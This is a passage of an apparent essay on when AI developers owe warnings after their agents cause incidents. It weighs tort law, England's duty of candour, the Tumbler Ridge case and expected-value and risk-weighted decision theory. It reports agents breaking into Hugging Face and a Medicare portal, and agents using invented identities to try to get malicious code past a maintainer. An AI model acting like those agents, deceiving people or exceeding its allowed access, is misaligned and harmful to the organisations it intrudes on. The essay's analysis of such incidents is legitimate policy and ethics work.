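Suppose that an engineer at OpenAI knew in August 2026 that an agent had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and that nobody had told the Australian government. The first condition is already hard to meet, because she does not know that anyone will suffer serious harm. That depends on what the agent copied and whether someone else could use the same security gap. Australian officials could investigate both, but they do not know that they need to. By contrast, De George was writing about defective products such as the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision, and an engineer at Ford could study that danger in the company's own crash tests.

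She can tell her manager the same day, but reaching the board might take weeks, and the gap in the portal may stay open all that time. De George's internal steps make good sense when the firm might fix the problem if the right person heard about it, but less sense when senior managers already know and have chosen to wait, as Reuters reported in the case of the wiki. *Tarasoff* raised a similar question when Moore argued that he had to obey Powelson, the superior who had overruled him, and Tarasoff's parents replied that his duty to people in danger came first. The Supreme Court of California left this unresolved because the complaints did not say when Powelson gave his order or what authority he had.

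The fourth condition is easier for her to meet than for many employees, since the developer's logs may show exactly when the agent entered the portal, although they would not prove the harm. On the fifth, an email to the portal's operators has a good chance of success because they can close the gap without OpenAI's help. But the personal risk is considerable, and the staff protections in California's SB 53 probably would not cover her.

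On a strict reading, De George's conditions would not oblige her to write to Canberra and might not even permit it. That seems too demanding for a private warning. He set the conditions for public accusations, which can seriously damage a firm even if they are wrong. An email to one government department does much less damage. He also sets stricter conditions for a duty than for permission because the employee may lose her job. OpenAI would not have faced that risk by sending the email itself, so it could not excuse its silence on the grounds that its engineer had no duty to speak.

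### Six tests and one near miss

Together, these rules and arguments suggest six questions. How grave is the harm? How likely is it? Can anyone identify the victim? Would disclosure help to prevent the harm? Would something short of disclosure work as well? What is the least disclosure that would work?

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test is a good case to try this view on. Agents with invented identities tried to get malicious code past the maintainer of a real software project and failed. Suppose the people running the test were deciding whom to tell.

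How serious the harm is depends on what the code would have done and who uses the project. Malicious code in a hobbyist's game might do little, while the same code in software that hospitals rely on could conceivably injure patients. The testers might find out what the code did by running it somewhere safe, but they could not easily list everyone who installs the project, so they would have to guess whether the danger met the rules that require death or serious bodily injury.

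The likelihood of harm is even harder to estimate. The chance of harm from this attempt fell almost to zero when the maintainer refused. But the agents might have approached the same project under another name, and other people's agents might try the same trick on other maintainers. The agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of the runs, but that figure comes from a test with particular tasks and internet access, so it does not measure how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. It also does not measure how many maintainers would have been fooled.

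Whether there is an identifiable victim depends on who counts as a victim. The testers could name the maintainer, but malicious code would mainly have hurt the project's users. A Canadian court might accept "the users of this project" as an identifiable group, but would be less likely to accept "everyone who maintains free software". Under *Tarasoff*, which is somewhat more flexible, a therapist need not interrogate a patient or investigate to discover the victim's name, but sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal it. Testers have less excuse than therapists for not identifying a victim, because they can often search their own logs to see where an agent went.

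A message to the maintainer could help prevent harm, since it would let them search for other contributions from the same agents. The testers could end the danger from that test by stopping the agents without telling anyone, but to be sure that nothing was left behind, they would have to inspect the project thoroughly themselves or ask the maintainer to. The least disclosure that would work is a short private note with the invented names and the dates. It reveals almost nothing and takes a few minutes to write, so the testers should send it, even though the legal rules would not clearly require them to.

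The six questions do not settle whether to warn anyone else. A public account of how the agents built up their false identities might help other maintainers, but it might also help people who want to copy the method. Nobody can say which maintainers are at risk, how likely an attempt is, or how many would read the warning and act on it. Two sensible people could apply all six questions honestly and still disagree because they guessed differently about the probability. Expected-value reasoning is meant to handle such guesses more systematically, but a threshold cannot guide a decision when nobody knows which side of it a case falls on.

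*Egdell* suggests a partial solution. The psychiatrist didn't have to show that W would kill again, because he reported to officials who were responsible for judging the risk and lacked a fact they needed. Testers who can't estimate the danger to other maintainers could likewise give a full account to a public body, if one exists with the skill to judge that danger.

A threshold can also fail when one company has many incidents, because each may fall below the threshold while the whole series exceeds it. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident had a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of seriously harming outsiders, a developer that considered them one by one could decide each time to say nothing. But across 80 independent incidents, the chance of at least one causing serious harm would be more than half.

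### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies already apply a threshold of this kind when a user's private chats suggest violence. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that on 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it, but did not tell the police.

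CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a police referral and decided against it. According to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that the flagged conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says roughly a dozen employees were involved and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its account is not neutral.

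OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to its statement in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that the company contacted them after the shooting. The British Columbia government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting.

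O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". That standard is narrower than the threshold in the company's statement, since a person can pose a risk without a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she said, the company would refer the same account to the police.

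The original decision seems to have depended largely on the requirement of imminence. If an attack is eight months away, a reviewer will probably not consider it imminent, however disturbing the chats are. The American lawyers' rule dropped imminence for this reason, and *Egdell* never required it. A reviewer applying either standard could have asked whether there was a present threat of violence at a later date. The public does not know enough about the chats to say what the answer should have been.

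OpenAI also had to consider the people it would report by mistake. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and far more of them will write about violence than will commit it, so Clark's objection applies on a much larger scale. According to Edelson, the company told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That distress is real, but small compared with eight deaths. The looser criteria should be judged by how many harmless people the police would visit for each attack they prevented, not by whether OpenAI would, in hindsight, report the shooter. O'Leary gives no figure for how many other accounts the criteria would catch.

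Banning the account was a step short of disclosure, and it did not work. Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But a company may lose track of a dangerous user once it has banned her, while the police can visit her home or speak to her family. O'Leary does not mention OpenAI reviewing previously banned accounts under the newer criteria.

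The case for silence is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own system. Van Rootselaar had a claim to privacy, as do the many harmless users whose chats look alarming, but a developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's network usually has nobody comparable to protect. OpenAI now accepts that it may need to call the police about a user without knowing whom she might attack, how or when. It could hardly demand more certainty before warning a hospital about its own agent, unless the possible harm was trivial. That warning would also be less intrusive, since it would mean emailing the hospital's security team rather than sending police to a teenager's home.

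## The view that whoever creates a risk must tell those exposed to it

A doctor who learns that a patient is dangerous did not create the danger, but OpenAI built the agents that broke into Hugging Face, set the tests they were taking, and stood to profit from the models it was testing. Hugging Face had no say in the tests and gained nothing from them. On the risk-creator view, these facts mean that the developer must warn the people it has put at risk unless it has a special reason to keep quiet.

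The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it, and looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. In the July breach, OpenAI made the decisions and expected the benefits, while Hugging Face only bore the risk. The doctor in Kipnis's case, by contrast, neither caused Wilma's danger nor gained from it.

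Who bears the burden matters most when nobody can estimate the danger. In August 2026 OpenAI knew that an agent had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but it may not have known whether anyone else could get in the same way. A developer that applied a threshold could wait for evidence that the danger was serious and likely, while one that accepted the risk-creator view would write to the Australian government at once unless it could name a good reason to wait.

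American courts also distinguish people who create a danger from people who merely know about one. *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn* (Bachar, 2024) explains that bystanders generally have no duty to warn strangers. A doctor can be in either position. In the 1978 California case *Tresemer v. Barke*, Morton Barke had fitted a patient with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors then considered safe. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, she later sued him, partly for failing to tell her about health risks he had since learned of. Barke had inserted the device himself, and warning her would not have breached another patient's confidentiality.

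Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI was more like the therapist in *Tarasoff* than someone who creates a risk, because the danger came from a user. The risk-creator view therefore adds little in this case, unless ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

### Dangers that come to light later

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 321 of its second Restatement of Torts applies to anyone who does something and later realises, or should realise, that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to someone else. That person must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if they could not have foreseen the risk when they acted.

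Nora Freeman Engstrom, in a 2025 review for the legal website Jotwell, adapts an example from the first Restatement. Mel lends his car to his neighbour Fielding, reasonably believing it is in good repair. That evening, Mel's wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. Mel does not tell Fielding, and the next day the brakes fail and Fielding is hurt in a collision. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he can be liable for not warning Fielding once he learned about the brakes.

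A developer might similarly argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. That may excuse the break-in but not silence once the developer knows about it. If the agent had changed software in a hospital's network, reasonable care would nearly always include telling the hospital, since the developer cannot inspect and repair the hospital's computers itself. The rule leaves some discretion. Engstrom points out that a driver whose car has stalled in the road may sometimes reasonably take no action. A developer might likewise reasonably do nothing if its logs proved that the agent had only read a public page.

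The rule has two weaknesses as a model for AI incidents. It covers only physical harm, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about copied datasets, or the German wiki's volunteers about 17,000 unwanted posts. Courts also seldom use it. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, whose paper Engstrom reviews, count 32 jurisdictions that have adopted the rule, but outside Texas and West Virginia they found fewer than ten cases that relied on it. They suspect many lawyers and judges have never heard of it.

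Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to adopt section 321 in a case about an accident with a skid loader, a small digging machine. But according to Midpage's *Domagala v. Rolland*, the court found that the operator owed a general duty of reasonable care, which a warning could satisfy. A hospital might therefore win an ordinary negligence claim where section 321 was unavailable.

### Warnings after a sale

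In 1988 John Lewis slipped while clearing snow from his driveway and lost four fingers in a snow blower. Ariens had sold the machine in 1966, studies of such accidents had appeared in 1971 and 1975, and Lewis had bought it second-hand in 1982. He argued that Ariens should have warned him. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), the judges adopted section 10 of the third Restatement's volume on products liability. It requires a seller to give a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

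1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Lewis still lost, because Ariens could not reasonably have been expected to find a man who bought the machine second-hand 16 years after it was first sold. The lower appeals court had added that some dangers might be so urgent and widespread that a manufacturer would have to reach second-hand buyers through the internet and the press.

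Manufacturers dread this duty because it has no obvious end. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes a description of post-sale warnings as "timeless" and a "monster duty". The duty would be much lighter for most AI developers. Suppose a developer discovers that a coding agent it sells sometimes deletes customers' files. It has a list of its customers, who do not know about the flaw and can switch the agent off once warned, and emailing them costs almost nothing. All four conditions hold, and section 10 covers property, so the duty applies even though nobody was in physical danger.

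But section 10 applies to companies that sell or distribute products. OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face the agents that attacked it, and one of the models behind them was unreleased. Developers also supply models that other companies build into their own products, and courts do not always require the maker of a component to warn the final user. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a company whose motor was inside a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a potential fire hazard. By analogy, a developer whose model runs inside a hospital's scheduling software might owe a warning only to the software company, or to nobody.

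### What English hospitals must tell their patients

England's duty of candour requires hospitals and other care providers to tell patients when something has gone wrong in their care. The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the duty, reproduces the law in its *Regulations for service providers and managers*. A provider that learns of a "notifiable safety incident" must, as soon as reasonably practicable, tell the patient in person, give a truthful account of everything it knows so far, explain what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and apologise. It must then write to the patient with the same account, the results of any further enquiries, and another apology.

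For National Health Service bodies, the duty of candour covers any unintended or unexpected incident that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, "could result in" death or at least moderate harm. They therefore cannot wait to see whether the patient gets worse. For other providers, the duty mostly applies only if harm appears to have happened already or the patient needs treatment to prevent it. *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour*, a note by the law firm Capsticks, explains that there is also a general duty to be open with patients, which has no threshold of harm.

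A doctor whose own mistake may have injured a patient has to tell that patient. People who compare AI developers to doctors usually have in mind a doctor keeping a patient's secrets, but a developer whose agent has broken into a hospital is much more like the doctor who may have caused an injury. A sceptic could reply that a hospital owes its patients candour because it has taken them into its care, whereas a developer has no prior relationship with the organisations its agents break into. This difference hardly favours the developer, because the organisations never agreed to any risk, whereas patients have at least agreed to treatment and its usual risks.

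Under a similar duty, OpenAI would have told the Australian government in August that an agent had entered the portal, listed what it did not yet know, and sent its findings later. This would also suit both kinds of recipient Chris Lehane described, because they would get an early notice and a full analysis.

Lawyers worry that an early apology will look like a confession. CQC's *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour* says the required apology is not an admission of liability and will not affect the provider's indemnity cover. AI developers would want a similar assurance, and in America they would need it from legislatures or courts. The CQC can fine a provider that breaches the English duty or remove its registration, according to the British government's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*. Even so, Ted Baker, the CQC's chief inspector of hospitals,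 conceded that openness was not yet fully part of hospital culture.

### The ethics of exposing other people to risk

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to have other people's actions put their health or property at risk. The right is *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations can override it. An absolute right would stop all traffic, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore asks what can justify an exception.

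Hansson rejects the usual rule in risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it. Under that rule, a factory's neighbours could bear all the health risk while everyone else took the profits. He also rejects the rule that each risk must benefit everyone exposed to it, since that would forbid driving across town past pedestrians who gain nothing from the trip. But people trade risks in complicated ways. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never buys, and use another product whose factory endangers people elsewhere. Hansson concludes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a wider system of shared risks that leaves her better off and gives her a fair share of the benefits.

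This rule is about imposing risks and does not directly require anyone to disclose them, but people who do not know about a risk cannot dispute whether the system that produces it is fair to them. Hugging Face, for example, might well accept that AI companies have to test how well their models can hack, and that it benefits from the resulting safer models. It might also insist on better isolation, compensation or an emergency phone number, but it cannot ask for these until it knows what the tests have done to it. This argument may support publishing general information about risky tests more than it supports notifying each victim, because a system can be fair to people who know few of its details.

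Klaus Steigleder, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, makes a case that fits individual warnings better. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), he argues that if people have a right not to be harmed by others, they also have a right not to be exposed by others to relevant risks of harm without sufficient reason. People who take risks have rights too, and must be free to take some risks that affect others. But they can decide whether to act, and the people affected have to live with the decision, so Steigleder thinks that the person taking a serious risk has to justify it.

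Steigleder rejects the objection that a risk affects nobody unless it leads to harm. In his example, two people find a pistol on a table, and Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith has still wronged him, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. Steigleder adds that it makes no difference whether Jones noticed. If he is right, a near miss can wrong someone who does not know it happened.

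Steigleder generally permits someone to create a risk if the harm would be minor, if they could fully compensate for it, or if they take proper precautions and can control the danger. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can buy another copy, but not if the book is an irreplaceable signed first edition. Careful driving is also permissible. If an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and might do serious harm, Steigleder would require a stronger justification for the risk, such as the informed and voluntary consent of the people affected.

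Once an agent has broken in, it is too late to ask for consent, but information can still protect people. The philosopher John Oberdiek compares risks to hidden traps, which limit where a person can safely go even if she doesn't know they are there. Steigleder replies that holes in a pavement limit her in the same way but are usually acceptable, because she can see them and the workers have fenced them off and left a safe way round. A stolen password in a public file is more like a hidden trap, and telling its owner lets them cancel it before a stranger uses it.

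### Duty of care in proposals for AI

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose making AI developers more open by expanding their duty of care, the legal standard of conduct people must meet to avoid harming others. They argue that the most capable models pose "systemic risks requiring expanded duties of care", even before anyone puts the models to a particular use. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

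Kierans and colleagues point out that an industry's usual practice does not determine what counts as reasonable care. In 1932 an American court decided that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Similarly, a developer that failed to warn a hospital could not safely defend itself by showing that other developers also kept quiet. Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear power, where operators can be liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should keep "clear responsibility for downstream harms from their systems, even if misused by others".

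Their main proposal is better documentation of risks and safety decisions, which would help courts, insurers and regulators more directly than it would help the owner of a hacked server. But they include coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities among the practices AI developers could learn from cybersecurity. They also argue that documentation protects responsible developers from liability. That may be true of a developer whose records show it took care, but California is using OpenAI's own count of failures against the company.

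After the Hugging Face breach, Timothy Laseter called for rapid disclosure because government and industry would learn from it. That is a good reason to tell a regulator or a competitor, but it does not imply that Hugging Face had a special claim to the information. Chris Parker's comparison with product recalls comes closer to the risk-creator view, since recalls exist largely to protect the people who own the product. As Buie-Moltz notes, the comparison is imperfect because a carmaker can usually find and replace a faulty part, but an AI system may behave differently with different instructions or surroundings. A useful warning about an agent might therefore have to describe the task and tools it had at the time of the incident.

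### Useless warnings, constant warnings and everyday risks

Some people cannot act on a warning. If an agent has copied a hospital's old appointment records, for example, the patients cannot undo this. Section 10 excuses the seller from warning them, because its purpose is to prevent harm. The duty of candour also has other purposes, so even after a patient has died, the hospital must inform someone who can lawfully act for the patient. The family can still ask questions, complain or seek compensation, even though it is too late to protect the patient.

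Developers are also poor judges of whether a warning would be useless. A hospital may know that the copied records include the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, and it can warn her. If the people at risk have no way to act, the developer can often tell someone who does. Under the official comments on section 10, anyone who can effectively reduce the risk is a suitable recipient of a warning, including people who never bought the product.

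Too many warnings may also teach people to ignore them. The Restatement's drafters suggested relaxing the duty to warn if a warning would cause "information overload", if the danger was obvious, or if it affected only a small percentage of customers. Rheingold and Feinglass (1997) opposed such changes. The concern about overload is reasonable because attention is limited, but overload depends on how many warnings each person gets, not how many a company sends. OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organisations by October 2026, but an organisation that received one of those messages was not overloaded by it.

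Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 developers each send a hospital 50 notices a year and that ten of the 1,000 require action. The staff will soon stop reading them. If the developers write only when an agent has accessed the hospital's systems, the hospital might get five notices and read them all. So the objection is a good reason to limit who receives each notice, but not to withhold a specific warning from the organisation it concerns.

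A harder objection to answer is that almost everything creates some risk. Stapleton (2009), in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture*, worries that a judge could read "creating a risk" to cover any conduct that was a factual cause of harm. A developer would then owe warnings to practically everyone its models had ever affected. The third Restatement limits the duty to harm "of a type characteristic of the conduct", which is meant to prevent this. In its example, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, upset by his team's defeat, falls down some stairs. Bill has no duty under this rule to help him, because falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. An intrusion into another company's network, however, is a characteristic risk of testing how well agents can hack.

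People also already know about ordinary risks. A driver need not warn pedestrians that there are cars on the road, but one who has spilled oil on a dark road should warn anyone approaching. Likewise, a developer has a duty to warn when something has gone wrong and left particular people in a danger they have no reason to suspect, not each time it trains a model.

These replies leave a fairly narrow duty. When a developer's system has exposed people to a specific risk that is neither trivial nor obvious, the developer should warn those it can identify, searching its logs if necessary, provided they could use the information. If it cannot identify them, it owes a public warning only when the danger is urgent and widespread. Otherwise, it should tell someone who can reduce the risk.

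This view gives a clearer answer about the UK AI Security Institute's test than the six questions did. On this view, the testers owed a message to the maintainer their agents tried to deceive. They owed nothing to other maintainers, however much a warning might have helped, because they had not exposed them to those agents. But Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models, and if those models tend to deceive maintainers whenever they have internet access, the companies have created a risk for every maintainer their customers' agents might approach.

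## Weighing a certain moderate loss against an unlikely great one by expected value

Neither the threshold view nor the risk-creator view gives a developer a way to compare a small chance of great harm with the trust it would lose by disclosing. Expected value does. To use it, one multiplies each possible loss by its chance, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the smallest total. For an AI incident, this means that the developer should disclose if

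*reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > trust cost*

The left-hand side is the averted harm. Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Under his test, a person is negligent if they leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the damage.

The case for disclosure depends on how much it would reduce the expected harm, so a 2 per cent chance of harm that a warning would remove is a better reason to disclose than a 10 per cent chance of the same harm that no warning can change. If a public report would also help other attackers, the developer has to subtract the harm they would do from the harm the report would prevent.

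### One incident worked through

Suppose an agent has copied login details from an outside company's server. The figures here are invented. Disclosing the incident would reduce trust by 10 units. If a stranger misused the login details, the harm would be 1,000 units. The chance of such misuse is 0.6 per cent, and disclosure would remove it because the company would change its passwords.

Disclosure then averts an expected 0.006 × 1,000 = 6 units of harm but causes a loss of 10, so the developer should keep quiet. Disclosure is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percentage point.

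This result supports the argument for silence less than it seems to. That argument relied on the loss of trust being certain and the harm being only possible, but in an expected-value calculation a certain loss of 10 counts the same as a 50 per cent chance of losing 20. Silence is better here only because the expected harm of 6 is less than the loss of trust of 10, and fairly small changes to the case can reverse the result.

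| Change to the case | Averted harm | Trust cost | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | Silence |
| The warning protects five equally exposed organisations | 30 | 10 | Disclosure |
| The trust loss is 1 a year for ever, at a 10 per cent discount rate | 6 | 10 | Silence |
| Silence carries a 50 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost 16 | 6 | 2 | Disclosure |

If the agent copied login details from five organisations and one announcement reaches them all, the developer pays the trust cost once and averts five times as much harm. It makes no difference whether the five risks are independent. If all five organisations use the same password, so that either all of them suffer or none does, the expected harm is still 0.006 × 5,000 = 30. (Some philosophers object to adding up small risks to different people in this way.)

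Expected value also avoids the problem that a threshold has with a long series of incidents. A developer gets the same answer whether it considers 80 incidents one by one or all together, as long as the harms and losses of trust can simply be added together.

The third row concerns the claim that disclosure does lasting damage. Even a loss that recurs every year forever can have a finite total, because people usually give less weight to losses further in the future. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a loss of 1 unit one year from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 today, the next year's loss as 0.83, and the one after that as 0.75. The endless series adds up to 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

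The answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5 per cent the same endless loss is worth 20, and at 2 per cent it is worth 50, which would outweigh even the warning to five organisations. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) reports that economists typically use rates between 2 and 10 per cent, and that the choice can largely determine the results of a climate model. Gardiner also objects that discounting makes distant catastrophes count for almost nothing. In an example he cites, losing all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion, in 500 years counts as a loss of $6 today at a rate of 5 per cent. A developer that discounts future harm to outsiders heavily but future losses of trust only lightly has therefore biased the calculation in its own favour.

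In the last row, the developer may lose trust even if it says nothing. A 50 per cent chance of losing 16 is an expected loss of 8, so the loss from disclosure is only 10 − 8 = 2 greater than the loss from silence. The break-even point falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2. OpenAI's experience with the German wiki shows that this risk is real. Exposure may well do more damage than an early admission, because the public learns of the concealment as well as the incident.

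### Attitudes to risk

Someone could accept every figure in the original case and still prefer to disclose. People who insure their houses usually pay more than their expected loss, and few of us think they are irrational. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) uses a theory that allows for such preferences. She argues that a rational person's choices depend on how good they think each outcome is, how likely they think it is, and their attitude to risk, which determines how much weight they give to worse outcomes compared with better ones.

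To apply the theory, one starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the chance, *p*, of doing at least that well. Buchak instead uses a *risk function* of *p* as the weight. One cautious risk function is *p*², which turns a chance of 0.5 into a weight of 0.25, so good outcomes count for less unless they are nearly certain.

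If the developer keeps quiet, the worst outcome is −1,000, but there is a 99.4 per cent chance that the outcome is 0.

- By expected value, silence scores −1,000 + (0.994 × 1,000) = −6.
- With the risk function *p*², silence scores −1,000 + (0.994² × 1,000) = −1,000 + 988.04 = −11.96.
- Disclosure leads to a certain loss of 10, so it scores −10 either way.

Disclosure is now the better choice. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, gives an equivalent calculation that makes the reason clearer. The weights of the outcomes must add up to 1, so the weight of the harm is 1 − 0.98804 = 0.01196, almost twice its probability of 0.006. For a person with this risk function, the break-even probability of harm is therefore about 0.5% instead of 1%.

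Now suppose that the company is slow to change its passwords, so disclosure only halves the chance of harm, to 0.3 per cent. The worst outcome of disclosing is then −1,010, because the developer loses trust and the harm happens anyway. There is a 99.7 per cent chance of an outcome 1,000 better than that. Disclosure scores −1,010 + (0.997² × 1,000) = −1,010 + 994.01 = −15.99. Silence still scores −11.96, so it is again the better choice. Even a cautious person values halving the risk at only about 6, which is less than the 10 lost in trust.

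A more cautious person might disagree, but Buchak thinks there are limits to how cautious anyone can reasonably be. She speculatively suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. The risk function *p*<sup>2.5</sup> comes near this, and with it silence still scores higher than the half-effective warning, at −14.93 against −17.48.

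The theory is awkward for anyone who thinks a developer should avoid a certain loss rather than a possible one. A cautious person accepts a moderate certain loss to escape a small chance of a great one, as people do when they buy insurance. Favouring silence because the harm is only possible therefore requires an appetite for risk. With the risk function √*p*, which gives extra weight to good outcomes, silence scores about −3. Buchak considers some appetite for risk reasonable when people gamble with their own prospects, but here a stranger may bear the harm.

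Buchak proposes the *Risk Principle* for choices that affect other people: unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. She imagines a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to make them late by repairing the belts, even if they would all rather have taken the risk.

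Buchak applies the principle to climate policy, where nobody can ask the people at risk what they would accept because they are not yet born. When an agent has copied an organisation's login details, the developer can easily ask the organisation, but it would have to explain what had happened, which would amount to notifying it. So the developer cannot justify silence by guessing that the organisation would have accepted the risk. A developer that is unwilling to ask should assume that the organisation is cautious.

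Caution matters less when the same gamble comes up many times, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Buchak therefore thinks people should judge a series of choices as a whole. Suppose a developer has 80 independent incidents like the original one. If it scores each separately with *p*² and adds up the results, silence comes to −957 and disclosure to −800. Scoring the whole series at once brings silence to about −807, almost a tie with disclosure. With thousands of incidents, a cautious developer and one that maximizes expected value would both choose silence. The case for silence would be much weaker if the incidents all came from one flaw in one model, since the harms might then all happen together.

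Buchak's theory is also controversial. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) defends the orthodox theory and argues that it can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's can. If he is right, a developer can justify accepting a certain loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 6 without abandoning orthodox decision theory, but it must admit that a simple sum of harms and lost trust leaves out something it cares about.

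### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Suppose an employee argues that an unreported incident has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe of a trillion units of harm. Disclosure would avert an expected 1,000 units, a hundred times the harm from lost trust. If a colleague calls the chance exaggerated, she can lower it to one in a trillion and make the catastrophe a thousand times worse, and the expected harm stays the same. On this reasoning, the developer should disclose practically everything, and the harm that an incident is likely to do hardly matters.

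The same reasoning can support silence. A public report might have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a terrorist the idea for an equally bad catastrophe. The decision would then depend on which of two minuscule chances was larger, and nobody can measure either.

One response is to ignore chances below some limit, as the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider the usual version fatally flawed, because the result depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a developer ignores any chance below 0.2 per cent. The 0.6 per cent chance of misuse in the worked example counts. But if the developer splits this into six ways a stranger might use the login details, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, it can ignore all six.

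Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fraction of the probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem of dividing up outcomes, since the six kinds of misuse are all together at the bad end. But if the fraction is 1 per cent, the method ignores the entire 0.6 per cent chance of misuse. Silence then scores 0 and disclosure −10, and silence would still score higher if the harm were a billion units instead of a thousand.

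Courts are less willing to disregard small chances. In 1966 the Privy Council, a British court that then heard appeals from Australia, ruled on a case in which a ship had leaked oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil had later caught fire. The chance of a fire had been very small, but the judges held that a reasonable person would have guarded against it because the possible damage was so great.

Any attempt to limit the influence of tiny chances runs into a paradox. In Beckstead and Thomas's story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. You accept, and he then offers 100 years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges,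 you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years of life with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- A *timid* theory sometimes allows you to refuse an enormous increase in the prize to avoid a minute fall in the odds.
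- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They note that the paradox also works with losses. A developer would rather lose 10 units of trust for certain than face a 99.9 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm. It would rather face that than a slightly smaller chance of causing 1,000, and so on. If every step is right and the preferences are transitive, it should accept the certain loss of trust to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible harm. The employee with her one-in-a-billion catastrophe is asking for that trade.

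Under Buchak's theory, a very small chance of a large enough harm still outweighs any loss of trust. With a cautious risk function, a smaller chance or a smaller harm is enough. The function *p*², for example, roughly doubles the weight on a tiny chance of harm.

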